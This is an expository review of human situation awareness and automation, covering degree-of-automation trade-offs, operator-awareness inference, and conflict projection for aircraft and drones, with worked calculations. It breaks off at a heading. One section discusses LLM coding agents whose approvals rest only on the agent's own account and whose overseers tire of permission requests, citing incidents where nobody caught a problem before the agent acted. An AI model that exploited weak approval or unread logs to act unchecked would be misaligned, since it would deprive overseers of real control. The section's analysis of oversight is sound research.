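Profiles describe systems well but are hard to compare, so researchers often rank systems by degree of automation. Other things being equal, a system has a higher degree if it automates the same stage at a higher level, automates a later stage, or both. For example, a system that predicts conflicts and suggests solutions ranks above one that only predicts them. Two systems can't be ranked this way if one does more at an early stage and the other does more at a later one. The ranking also doesn't show how much more automated one system is than another.

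Wickens and his coworkers expected a higher degree of automation to improve performance when the automation works but worsen it when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the idea in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment, first by degree of automation, with manual work at 0, and then by each outcome. Conditions that did not differ significantly received tied ranks. For example, if one of three conditions produced better performance than the other two, it got rank 3 and the others got 1.5 each. The team then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders, and averaged it across experiments.

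| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | .509 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −.337 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −.242 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 |

All four correlations are in the predicted direction, but the evidence on awareness is weak. Of the 11 experiments that measured it, five found lower awareness with more automation, four found no effect and two found higher awareness. The average correlation was barely significant (p = 0.049) on a one-tailed test, which tests for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would have given about 0.10. Without the most negative result, from a study by Li and colleagues that was unpublished at the time, the average shrinks to −.22 and is no longer significant.

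The team also combined very different measures of awareness. They accepted SAGAT and SART scores, and counted some errors, such as following wrong advice without noticing, as signs of lost awareness. This is close to the circular reasoning that critics of the concept complain about, since a complacent operator might make the same error with good awareness of everything else. The meta-analysis is stronger evidence that people do worse after a failure than that lost awareness is the reason.

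Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathered or analyzed information with automation that also helped to select actions. In these experiments, the correlation rose to .68 for routine performance and fell to −.90 for manual performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the critical boundary lies between analysis and action selection. They suggested that choosing an action oneself helps memory, just as psychologists have found that people remember words better when they generate them than when they read them.

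The −.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and the same three researchers, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, ran both. The boundary makes psychological sense and agrees with the advice from 2000, but a correlation from two related experiments can't establish where it lies.

The team found no level below which automation was harmless, and doubted the common view that a medium level is best. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever their ability to take over would matter. They also looked for evidence that better displays reduce the harm and found none, but they had too few studies to rule it out. A NASA lecture nevertheless proposes transparency as a remedy.

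### The dispute over realistic work

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the trade-off applies to experts doing complex work. They tested it in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear plant simulator, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. Awareness increased with the degree of automation. The expected effects on workload and performance after a failure did not appear.

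A year earlier, Jamieson and Skraaning had pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested people other than students. Three of those four measured awareness, and none found that the degree of automation affected it. All five experiments that found lower awareness had tested students, who usually had a few hours of training at most. An expert may keep track of a process from habit and long knowledge, even when automation leaves them less to do.

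Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether levels of automation mean much outside the laboratory. They cite an aviation report that several airlines trained pilots to use fixed levels and then abandoned the levels. Pilots can switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer on and off in many combinations, which don't form a single scale from less to more automation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the concept useful, and nobody said yes.

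*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides from 2018, describes an attempt to classify six plant scenarios from records of how often and how long the automatic devices ran. Almost any ranking was possible, depending on the formula. A scheme that separates two clearly defined experimental conditions may not work for ranking scenarios in a plant where hundreds of devices switch on and off.

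Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied to the plant experiment in 2020 with five objections, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most serious is that the automation under study never failed. A valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close, but the software that guided crews through the procedure kept working, and such software ought to help with a stuck valve. To test the lumberjack effect, the experiment would have needed the software to recommend a wrong step or shut down.

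The measure of awareness was also unusual, because operators had to identify which plant readings were important at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open, so the questions may have tested operators' mental models more than their current awareness. Wickens and colleagues add that the study did not measure routine performance and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the predicted pattern, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave little weight to those ratings when they reported them.

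The reply shows that the experiment doesn't refute the lumberjack effect. It doesn't show that the effect occurs among experts, and Wickens and colleagues accept that this question remains open. The plant study suggests that more automated procedures don't necessarily make crews worse at handling faults in the equipment itself. Similarly, a drone operator may cope well with a failed motor while the flight software works, but badly when the flight software is at fault.

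### Tests from 2025

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) compared the two sides of the boundary. They had 204 students manage simulated air traffic. For half the students, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students judged which pairs would come too close and separated them. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet, and it recorded the change in a log. Both versions handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six.

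Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer than the others to resolve conflicts the automation missed, but they resolved about as many and raised fewer false alarms. The experiment therefore supports part of the lumberjack effect, at least for novices. The cause of the delay is uncertain because Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness. The students with the higher degree of automation also trusted it more, and had spent the session watching the software resolve conflicts while the others practiced resolving them.

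In this experiment, students missed more conflicts when their workload was above their own average. The usual account of the out-of-the-loop problem does not predict this, because it says operators fail when automation leaves them with too little to do and their attention drifts. Giving operators more manual work to keep them engaged could therefore backfire if they are already busy.

The benefits of decision automation are easier to demonstrate. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues reported that people managing simulated uncrewed vehicles decided faster and more accurately when software recommended what to do. Degree of automation is also still part of current theory. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) describes a model by Wickens and others of how much people depend on a decision aid. The model includes the aid's reliability and transparency,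 the difficulty of the problem, and the degree of automation, meaning whether the aid only diagnoses a situation or also recommends an action.

### Changing the level during the work

The level of automation can change during operation. Parasuraman and colleagues allowed for adaptive automation, in which the system changes the level to suit conditions. The drone's software might start choosing the route when the operator is overloaded and return that task when the workload falls. In adaptable automation, the operator decides when to change the level. Either arrangement could in principle provide the benefits of high automation when they are needed and still involve the operator often enough to preserve awareness.

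Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies that compared automation that changes level with fixed automation or manual work. On average, with changing levels, task performance was about 0.35 standard deviations better, workload 0.50 lower and safety 0.30 better. The safety category combines awareness scores with the detection of critical events and recovery from failures, so it can't show how much awareness improved. Johnson gives all three figures as approximations with the same margin of ±0.25, so they are best treated as rough. Only two of the studies tested people's manual skill afterward. One found no significant difference, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation.

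The condition that triggers a change seems to matter. Johnson found the largest gains when systems responded to the operator's state, such as signs of high workload, and the smallest and least consistent gains when they responded to poor performance. An operator who is about to correct a small mistake may resent software that steps in first, or worry that it will do so again. In earlier experiments by Juergen Sauer and colleagues, changes triggered by performance sometimes increased fatigue and anxiety.

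Adaptive automation also requires the operator to keep track of who is doing what. Johnson warns that an operator who misses a change may wait for the automation to handle a problem that is now the operator's responsibility. Changing the level of automation to protect awareness can therefore reduce it, unless each change is obvious. How much time the operator needs after such a change is a question for research on takeovers.

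### Agents that carry out all four stages

An agent built on a language model usually works at every stage. A coding agent asked to speed up a website will search the files, work out why the pages load slowly, choose a change, make it and run tests, then start again with the results. Yan (2026) observes in *Losing and Reclaiming Control* that the person sees all this as a single chat turn. In the 30 coding-agent incidents Yan reconstructed, no report described anyone noticing a problem before the action began.

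The framework can still describe such an agent, but only with several profiles. Within a minute, the agent may read files without mentioning it (level 8), edit them and report the edits (level 7), and ask before deleting anything (level 5). Averaging these levels would hide the differences that matter to the person in charge.

The levels also mean less when the early stages are fully automated. An air traffic controller can check a suggested turn against the radar picture before approving it, but someone approving an agent's command often has only the agent's account of what it found and why the command is needed. If that account is wrong, the approval provides little protection, even though the system is still at level 5. The duty to inform at level 7 is similarly weak, because a log of thousands of lines satisfies it even if no one can read it.

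Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing such agents wears down the abilities it requires. The user has to follow a long plan, its current state and the actions already taken, while answering frequent requests for permission. People tire of these requests and stop reading them closely, and experienced developers may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Approving a request without reading it turns level 5 into something close to level 7. This is a position paper that draws on research into older automation and early studies of AI users, and it reports no new experiment. The prediction is reasonable because these agents operate well past the boundary between analysis and action selection, but it is less certain for experts because it is unclear whether that boundary matters for them.

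Newer schemes rate the whole agent by what is left for the person to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes five roles for the user, from operator, who directs everything the agent does, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer, who can only watch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts these roles and calls for stricter controls as the user's part shrinks.

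Roles are easier to explain than four separate ratings, and they suit agents whose stages aren't clearly distinct. But a person's role gives little indication of what that person knows. Of two users who are both approvers, one might see the error messages, the diagnosis and the files that a proposed change would affect, while the other sees only a command and a button. The second user has little information on which to base an approval.

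## How an agent models the situation, its human partner and itself

To give a person the information needed for an approval, an agent must have that information and some estimate of what the person already knows. The National Academies committee therefore asks for an agent to keep three models up to date during the work, covering the task environment, the human teammate, and the agent's own performance and limits. For the inspection drone, they might look like this.

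| Model | What goes in | What the software computes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task environment | Camera, position, battery and wind readings, the flight plan, the current division of work | Where things are, how far the job has got, who is responsible for what | It misses an object, or keeps using a division of work that has changed |
| Teammate | The operator's gaze, commands and response times | What the operator has probably noticed and intends to do | It mistakes a glance for understanding, or copies its own errors into its model of the operator |
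| The agent itself | Sensor faults, past errors, how familiar the current input is | How reliable its outputs are and whether it can finish the job | It gives high confidence to a wrong answer in unfamiliar conditions |

An agent's model of its teammate has to cover more than what the teammate knows. *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) separates a partner's mental states, such as goals and beliefs, from resources such as skill and the capacity to process information. For example, an operator may know about a fault but be too busy to deal with it.

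### From sensor readings to a map

Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, describe each step for a robot that follows a person around a house. One program searches the color image for objects that fit written labels, such as "blue cup", and gives each a confidence score. The robot keeps household objects that score at least 0.4. A second program traces each object's outline, and the depth camera's readings inside that outline give the object's distance. The robot then places the object on a map of the house using this distance, the object's direction and the robot's own position.

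The robot also has to work out whether the cup on the table is the one it saw earlier in the sink. It pairs the cups in view with the cups on its map so that the total distance between paired cups is as small as possible. This works only if the robot starts with a complete map and someone tells it whenever an object enters or leaves the house. Otherwise, it would mistake a new cup for an old one.

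The robot's map stores a single location for each object, with no margin of error. Many tracking programs store the margin too and use it to weigh new readings against old estimates. Suppose the drone's software is tracking a repair truck that has been hidden by trees. It estimates that the truck is 100 meters along the power line, with a standard deviation (a typical error) of 4 meters. The camera then finds the truck at 106 meters, with a standard deviation of 2 meters. The software weights each figure by one over the square of its standard deviation:

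(100/16 + 106/4) / (1/16 + 1/4) = 104.8 meters

The standard deviation of the new estimate is 1.8 meters, smaller than either of the others. But if the camera has found a different truck, the software now assigns more confidence to a wrong location.

A person and an agent may understand the same scene differently. The National Academies committee notes that people and AI systems have different sensors and will probably also use different mental models to interpret what they detect. The operator can hear a helicopter that is outside the drone camera's view, while the drone measures a wind that the operator can't feel on the ground. Even when both look at the same dark patch on an insulator, the operator may see a bird's nest where the software labels a crack.

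### What the partner has had a chance to see

The household robot keeps a second map for what the person knows. It finds the person in the camera image and assumes they are looking in the direction their torso faces, because it can't reliably detect the angle of the head from across a room. It then selects the objects on its own map that are in the person's field of view and not blocked by a wall, and updates their locations on the second map. If the person has been out of sight, the robot works out a possible route from where it last saw them to where they reappeared, and adds what they would have seen along it.

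Kolb and colleagues tested this in a simulated house where most of the objects had moved while the owner was out. As the owner walked through the rooms, the robot estimated where the owner believed each object to be, with an average error of 0.36 meters. Giving the robot perfect data about the scene barely changed the error. But the owner was a simulated character with perfect perception, whose beliefs changed by the same rules as the robot's. The experiment therefore shows that the geometry works but provides little evidence about real people, who can walk past a cup without noticing it.

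*Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (Kolb and Feigh, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 30 people cooked soup with a robot in a video game. Every 30 seconds the game paused and the players answered two questions, such as where the closest tomato was. Software predicted each player's answers from what the player had been able to see. Its predictions scored only about 50 to 75 percent against the real answers, whether it used handwritten rules or the language model GPT-4. Giving the robot a view of the whole kitchen did not fix this. The players had usually seen the changes that mattered but apparently didn't always remember them, so the software mainly lacked a model of human attention and memory.

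The game also showed how an agent's mistakes can spread to its model of a partner. In one scene, the player put a plate down on a counter outside the robot's view. The robot's map still showed the plate in the player's hands, and the robot built its model of the player from that map, so it wrongly assumed the player believed this too. The inspection drone would have a similar problem with the helicopter, because its software can't record that the operator has seen an aircraft that isn't on the drone's map.

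### Evidence from gaze, actions and response times

An agent can also look for signs in the operator's behavior that they have noticed a problem. Each sign is weak evidence, and the agent can combine them with Bayes' rule. Suppose one of the drone's motors starts to overheat and a warning appears on the display. At first, the agent puts the probability that the operator has noticed at 0.5. The operator then glances at the display. The probability of a glance is 0.8 if the operator has noticed the fault and 0.3 if not, since people also check displays out of habit.

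P(noticed, given the glance) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

Five seconds then pass without a response. The probability of this is 0.2 if the operator has noticed and 0.9 if not.

P(noticed, given both) = (0.727 × 0.2) / (0.727 × 0.2 + 0.273 × 0.9) ≈ 0.37

The lack of response outweighs the glance, so the operator has probably missed the warning. But this result depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. An operator who is talking to air traffic control might notice the warning and still not respond for five seconds. If the probability of such a delay after noticing is 0.6 instead of 0.2, the same behavior gives a 0.64 probability that the operator has noticed. The calculation also covers only perception, not comprehension.

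To learn such probabilities from data, researchers need to know what people noticed. In *Modeling Drivers' Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance*, Biswas, Gupta and colleagues had 20 people drive in a virtual reality simulator and press a button on the steering wheel whenever they noticed a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. A neural network then used the last ten seconds of gaze and the positions of the objects to predict which objects the driver was aware of. It was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing "unaware" and 47 percent for assuming the driver was aware of every object they had looked at. People notice things out of the corner of their eye and look at things without taking them in. The button presses are an imperfect record of awareness, because a driver who noticed a cyclist but forgot to press the button was counted as unaware.

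Qu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Will You Be Aware?*, predicted people's awareness of an incident as a whole. They analyzed data from 30 people who practiced chest compressions on a mannequin while a headset displayed the depth and rate of each push. Without warning, the mannequin bled or vomited, or a virtual ambulance arrived. People with better awareness, as judged from their reactions and a questionnaire, made larger and faster eye movements and spent less time looking at the virtual display. A neural network using only eye movements distinguished good from poor awareness with 83 percent accuracy in people whose data it had not been trained on. This figure isn't comparable with the 72 percent for drivers, which is for awareness of each object on a road.

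*Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness*, by Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues at the University of Colorado, relied on actions that were already part of the job, whereas eye tracking requires extra equipment. Fifteen people each completed 12 simulated spacecraft dockings. They kept a space station centered in a camera view, responded to a light, called out fuel and distance readings, and chose a voltage with advice from an automated system that was right 75 percent of the time. The team measured trust by the time taken to confirm the voltage, workload by the share of time the light stayed lit, and awareness by the share of readings called out. Participants also rated all three on questionnaires after each docking, and the team used statistical models to try to predict those ratings.

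The table shows how well the models predicted ratings from people whose data was not used to build them. For trust and awareness, the measure is Q², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average rating. For workload, it is the share of predictions within one level of the rating on a ten-level scale.

| | Action alone | With task information | With personal background too |
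|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (Q²) | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Awareness (Q²) | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Workload (within one level) | 56% | 71% | 75% |

The actions alone predicted almost nothing about a new person's trust or awareness. Adding task information, such as how accurately the person tracked the station, raised the figure for awareness to 0.51, but the procedure for choosing predictors had dropped the callouts from that model. The awareness ratings came from SART, whose scores fall as task demands rise. A model that includes the difficulty of the docking can therefore predict part of the score without any evidence of what the person knew. Kintz and colleagues acknowledge SART as a limitation and explain that their trials were too short to interrupt with questions.

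Smith, Endsley and Clark (2026), in *Predicting Situation Awareness From Physiological Signals*, used an objective measure of awareness instead. (This is a different Endsley.) Their models used signals including brain activity and eye movements to predict total awareness with a Q² of 0.36. The figure was 0.14 for perception, 0.26 for projection and 0.00 for comprehension. An agent with these sensors could partly estimate an operator's overall awareness but could not tell whether the operator understood the situation.

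### Detecting mismatched mental models

The same Bayesian method can compare what two people think they are doing. After some heart operations, a junior anesthesiologist gives the patient protamine, a drug that restores clotting. It has to be given gradually, because giving it all at once can cause a life-threatening reaction. A junior who expects to give it all at once has a different mental model from the surgeon, and a sterile drape between them hides the mistake.

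Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, treat each person's understanding as a hidden value x, in this case "gradually" or "all at once". For each person, the program calculates

P(x | actions) ∝ P(x) × π(a₁ | s₁, x) × π(a₂ | s₂, x) × …

where π(a | s, x) is the probability that someone with understanding x takes action a in state s. It picks the most probable x for each person and reports a mismatch if they differ.

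The researchers simulated 300 operations, and in 155 of them the junior had the wrong understanding. Using only events up to the surgeon's request for the drug, the program caught 119 of these mismatches (76.8 percent). Its overall accuracy was 66.3 percent, which implies about 65 false alarms among the 145 teams with no mismatch. Seo and colleagues consider false alarms less critical when lives are at stake, but surgeons might soon ignore a system that wrongly interrupted almost half of those teams. In a second simulation, in which one nurse asked another for a tool, the program caught 75.9 percent of mismatches partway through the task. It caught 98.5 percent using the complete record, but by then it would be too late to prevent a wrong delivery.

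No people took part in these tests. The program also had the exact probabilities that generated the simulated behavior, which it would not have for a real team. These included an assumption that juniors who communicate more are less likely to be mistaken.

A later system, *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), learned its probabilities from recordings of 40 people who did two computer tasks with a robot partner and marked where they intended to go next. In one task, both partners had to lift the same box but often couldn't see each other. *Socratic* infers each partner's intention, estimates the score the pair is heading for and compares it with the score expected from the best available plan. If the difference is large enough, it pauses the task and recommends that plan. In a randomized trial, 30 people with this help averaged 90.8 points on the box task, compared with 78.6 for 30 people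 without it. On a flood rescue task, those with help saved an average of 6.1 of seven victims, compared with 5.3 for those without.

It isn't clear how much of this gain came from inferring intentions. Socratic could see the whole task area while the players saw only part of it, and the comparison group received no advice. A fairer test would give a third group equally well-informed advice at fixed times.

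### Whether an agent can recognize its own limits

An agent can't directly measure how wrong it is, because it would need the truth for comparison. Kolb and colleagues could calculate the error in their robot's map only because the simulator recorded where everything was. A robot in a real house has to rely on indirect signs that its map is wrong.

Disagreement between sources is one sign of an error. The household robot accepts a possible person at a confidence of 0.1, so that it rarely misses anyone. It then discards any detection that doesn't overlap by at least 30 percent with a detection in the depth image, which removed nearly all the false detections. The drone could similarly check its position from satellite navigation against the pylons in its camera images. Such checks fail when the sources share an error, as with the outdated mast height.

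Another sign is low confidence. A confidence score is most useful when it is calibrated, meaning that about 80 percent of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right. Developers can check calibration on recorded cases, but the result may not hold in other conditions. If developers trained the drone's software only on images of clean and cracked insulators, it may label a frosted one "cracked" with a confidence of 0.95. Software can also flag images that differ from its training data, but it may still label some of these correctly and mislabel some ordinary ones.

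An agent can therefore recognize some of its limits, mainly those its designers anticipated. The National Academies committee left open whether this would improve coordination with people or the timing of handovers to them. The same question applies to the agent's model of its partner, because estimates that work for one operator may fail for the next. *Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness* (2025), another Colorado project, aims to reduce that problem with models that work across operators.

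### The Agent Teaming Situation Awareness framework

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, describe how the situation awareness of a person and an agent becomes that of a team. In their account, both partners follow the same basic cycle: a mental model guides action, the action changes the world or brings in new information, and the result updates the mental model.

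A third cycle, for the team, consists of "teaming understanding" (what the partners have established about the team, the task and how to communicate), "teaming control" (how they divide and carry out the work) and the world they share. Each partner exchanges information and actions with the team through a "transactive part".

For example, once the drone reports a headwind and its remaining range, both facts become part of the teaming understanding. The partners agree on a closer landing site, and the operator clears people from the site while the drone flies there.

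Gao and colleagues object that most earlier models treated the machine only as something for people to be aware of. They include the National Academies report in this criticism, which seems unfair, since the report calls for agents that model their teammates and themselves. Their framework helps locate failures, such as when one partner had information and never passed it on. But it is a conceptual proposal without experimental support, and it gives no method for calculating how good a team's understanding is.

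### Five gaps between required and actual awareness

An estimate of what the operator knows is useful only when compared with what the operator needs to know, which changes during the work. For *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people with repeated experience of working with robots. Their fields included disaster response, mine inspection, surgery and crafts, according to *Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human-Robot Teams* (2025), a summary from CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the study.

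The study drew five types of gap from the interviews: latency, loss, inaccuracy, incomplete awareness and excess awareness. The drone's operator might find out late that the battery is low, lose track of where the drone is, or have the wrong landing site in mind. The operator might also know that the drone has turned without knowing why, or be monitoring rotor speeds that don't matter. According to the study, such gaps lead to delayed, missed, faulty or unnecessary actions, as well as confusion and overload.

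Excess awareness is the most unusual item on the list, because researchers often assume that more awareness is better. Senaratne and colleagues argue that an operator may need to know very little while a capable robot does an easy job, and much more when conditions get worse. An agent that detected excess awareness should show the operator less information. The interviews can't show how common each gap is or how much harm it does, and none of the experiments on gaze or physiology described above estimated what people needed to know from moment to moment.

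### The privacy cost

To estimate an operator's awareness, an agent may have to record where the operator looks, how fast they respond and their brain activity. The same data can reveal tiredness or illness, and an employer could use them to rate workers. A wrong estimate could then count against someone who had been paying attention. Researchers have given these risks little consideration. Kolb and colleagues mention privacy only as a reason to run a small language model locally. Designers could also process gaze data on the operator's own device, delete the recordings and keep the estimates out of personnel files.

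Agents could collect less personal information about operators, at least for estimating the awareness of new people. Kintz and colleagues asked participants how they had slept and how often they played video games, and tested their reaction times. Making this information available to the awareness model reduced its accuracy for new people from 0.51 to 0.23.

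## How the near future is projected and compared

An operator who knows where the helicopter is now still has to estimate where it will be when the drone gets there, and so does the drone's software. They use different methods, and their projections can differ even when they have the same facts about the present.

### How a person projects

People project by running a mental model forward. An operator who knows that this type of drone slows down before landing, and that a headwind is holding it back, can imagine the next two minutes step by step and see that the drone will still be in the air when the helicopter arrives. The result depends on the model, which in turn depends on experience. According to *From 911 to Hospital*, projection is what most separates experts from novices, and it allows a paramedic to anticipate a patient's decline before the clinical signs are obvious. Pilots always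 need to project. *Situation Awareness and Workload in Aviation* points out that an aircraft responds to its controls with a delay, which forces pilots to predict.

A mental model can include things that are hard to put into a formula, such as a helicopter pilot's habit of following the river, but it is much worse at geometry. People systematically misjudge how soon two moving objects will meet, so Pankok, in *Mitigating Biases in Time-To-Contact Judgments with General Aviation Cockpit Displays*, looked for displays that would reduce these errors.

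### How a machine projects

Most machine projection starts from measured motion. Kuchar and Yang's 1997 *Survey of Conflict Detection and Resolution Modeling Methods* sorts 33 models from aviation and shipping and identifies three ways of projecting the current situation forward. A nominal projection continues the current motion, usually in a straight line, without allowing for changes. A worst-case projection assumes the other craft will do the most harmful thing it could, such as turning directly toward you. A probabilistic projection covers many possible paths and weights each by how likely it is.

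Eighteen of the models were nominal, nine probabilistic and six worst-case. The three systems already in everyday use were all nominal, including TCAS, the collision warning system on airliners. Kuchar and Yang thought the probabilistic approach struck a reasonable balance, since worst-case projection protects against maneuvers that almost never happen and can severely reduce how much traffic an airspace can hold. But they warned that the probabilistic approach's logic is hard to explain to operators, who may therefore trust it less, and that the right probabilities may be unknown.

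Software can estimate the chance of a conflict by simulation. It repeats the same calculation thousands of times with slightly different positions and velocities, then counts how often the aircraft come too close.

A machine can also project from a declared plan, such as a filed route, instead of current motion. Only two of the 33 models did this.

### The closest approach of two aircraft

Suppose a traffic feed now gives the drone's software the helicopter's position. Measured from the drone, the helicopter is at r = (6000, 800), or 6,000 meters ahead and 800 meters to the left. Its velocity relative to the drone is v = (−100, −10) meters per second, and both aircraft are at the same height. If neither turns or changes speed, the helicopter's position after t seconds will be r + vt. The distance between them is smallest when

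t = −(r·v) / (v·v)

The top of the fraction is 6000 × (−100) + 800 × (−10) = −608,000, and the bottom is 100² + 10² = 10,100. The closest approach is therefore 608,000 / 10,100 ≈ 60.2 seconds away. By then the helicopter will be at about (−20, 198), which is 199 meters from the drone.

Fazlur Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification on state-based conflict detection and resolution algorithms*, use the same calculation for drones. Their formula has no minus sign because they subtract the velocities in the opposite order. Their software reports a conflict if the aircraft will come closer than a set distance within a set look-ahead time. Airliners have to stay about 5 nautical miles apart, but drones typically need only 50 to 200 meters.

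If the required distance is 200 meters, the drone and the helicopter are in conflict by one meter for less than half a second, but if it is 150 meters, they aren't in conflict.

### How uncertainty grows with look-ahead

A margin of one meter means nothing unless the measurements are that good. Suppose the relative position has a standard deviation of 30 meters on each axis and the relative velocity has one of 2 meters per second. The position error stays the same as the software looks further ahead, but the velocity error adds another 2 meters for every second. If the two errors are independent, the combined error on each axis is

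√(30² + (2t)²)

which comes to 124 meters at 60 seconds and 601 meters at 300 seconds. At five minutes nearly all of it comes from the velocity.

The table shows how this affects a warning in two encounters. The software projects a direct hit in one and a miss of 199 meters in the other. The required distance is 150 meters, and the errors follow a normal distribution.

| Time before closest approach | Error on each axis | Chance of conflict, projected hit | Chance of conflict, projected miss of 199 m |
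|---|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds | 601 m | 20% | 19% |
| 60 seconds | 124 m | 77% | 34% |
| 15 seconds | 42 m | over 99% | 12% |

Five minutes ahead, the software can hardly distinguish a collision course from a safe pass, and about four in five warnings would be wrong. Fifteen seconds ahead, it can distinguish them easily, but the drone has little time left to get out of the way. A designer who wants earlier warnings has to accept more false ones or get better measurements. The share of false warnings also depends on how rare real conflicts are. The table's figures are optimistic because they assume that neither aircraft turns, and the chance of a turn rises with every minute.

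A fixed look-ahead time also makes detection unreliable at its limit. Fazlur Rahman and colleagues found that when two drones are on course to come too close at exactly the look-ahead time, the software detects the conflict less than half the time. Small errors are about as likely to put that moment just outside the limit as just inside it, and some also make the drones appear to pass at a safe distance. The effect is limited because the software repeats the check as the drones get closer, which gives it many more chances to detect the conflict.

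### Drawing the projection on the screen

A predictor display draws the projected paths for the operator. Wickens and Morphew (1997), in *Predictive Features of a Cockpit Traffic Display*, tested one with 15 flight instructors in a simple simulator. In each flight, the pilot headed for a waypoint while one other aircraft approached, usually on a course that would bring it too close. The basic display drew a line showing where the pilot's aircraft would be over the next 45 seconds. A second version added a similar line for the intruder. A third also drew a "threat vector", which pointed toward the intruder's position at closest approach and slid toward the pilot's aircraft as that moment neared.

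Each addition reduced the number of predicted conflicts, meaning times when the pilot was on course for one. Actual conflicts also fell, but this effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Ratings of mental demand fell too, mostly because of the intruder's line. To find out whether the extra lines kept pilots' eyes on the screen, Wickens and Morphew had them watch for faint marks along its top edge, as a stand-in for looking out of the window. Pilots took about four seconds to respond and caught about 70 percent of the marks with all three displays, so the lines made the traffic task easier without freeing any attention for the view outside.

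The result for predicted conflicts probably overstates the benefit of the threat vector. With that display, both aircraft lit up whenever a conflict was predicted, so pilots could see what the experiment was counting and steer until it went away. More importantly, the intruder never changed its speed or heading, so the prediction was always right as long as the pilot did nothing. An experiment like this can show that a correct projection helps, but not how pilots respond when the projection is wrong.

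### Why sharing a plan can beat extrapolation

A straight-line projection fails as soon as the other aircraft turns or levels off. The information needed to correct it is often on board that aircraft. The pilot may have set the autopilot to stop descending at 17,000 feet, or programmed a route with a left turn in three minutes. If the aircraft transmits these settings, others can include the level-off or turn in their projections.

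Barhydt and Hansman (1997), in *Experimental Studies of the Effect of Intent Information on Cockpit Traffic Displays*, tested how much of this information pilots can use. Eight airline pilots, responsible for keeping their own distance from other aircraft, flew five traffic scenarios with each of four displays. The first, the standard TCAS display, showed where the other aircraft were and whether they were climbing or descending. The second added their headings, a side view, and a colored band on the pilot's own path wherever a straight-line projection predicted a conflict. The third added the target heading and altitude set in each intruder's autopilot. The fourth showed each intruder's programmed route, and the colored band also appeared if that route led to a conflict.

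The band based on the route appeared 72 seconds earlier on average, and pilots began to maneuver earliest with the display that showed it. In a scenario with two intruders, they had 160 seconds of warning instead of 56, acted 78 seconds sooner and had significantly fewer violations of the minimum distance. But in a scenario where an aircraft overtook and descended, the band appeared at the same moment on all three enhanced displays, and the route made no clear difference. Across all the scenarios, violations seemed to fall as the displays showed more intent, but the differences were not significant.

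The earlier warning apparently helped more than the picture of the route. More than half of the pilots found the route display too cluttered, and they preferred the one with autopilot settings. Pilots who moved at least two minutes ahead always kept their distance, but those who waited until the last 20 seconds failed to do so in more than 80 percent of cases. A second experiment with eight other pilots found little difference between a warning limited to two minutes ahead and one with no practical limit. That fits the arithmetic above, in which the extra minutes mostly add uncertainty.

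In one event in the first experiment, an intruder descended toward the pilot's aircraft but was going to level off safely 1,000 feet above it. The straight-line projection wrongly continued through the pilot's altitude, so the conflict band appeared. The third and fourth displays also showed the altitude at which the intruder planned to level off, but pilots still took avoiding action in five of six cases with the third display and all four with the fourth. They may not have noticed the planned altitude, or may have been unwilling to rely on it for their safety. Ten cases are too few to tell which, but they suggest that people won't necessarily use a correct plan when a more prominent warning contradicts it.

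Ships can also exchange plans. *Supporting Situation Awareness on the bridge* (2015) describes a service called "intended routes", which experienced bridge officers tried in simulated port approaches. Each ship transmits the next several waypoints of its voyage plan. An officer can call up another ship's route on the electronic chart, point to a place on it and see where their own ship will be when the other one gets there. This lets the officer judge how close the ships will come when their planned routes include turns.

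### When the plan changes

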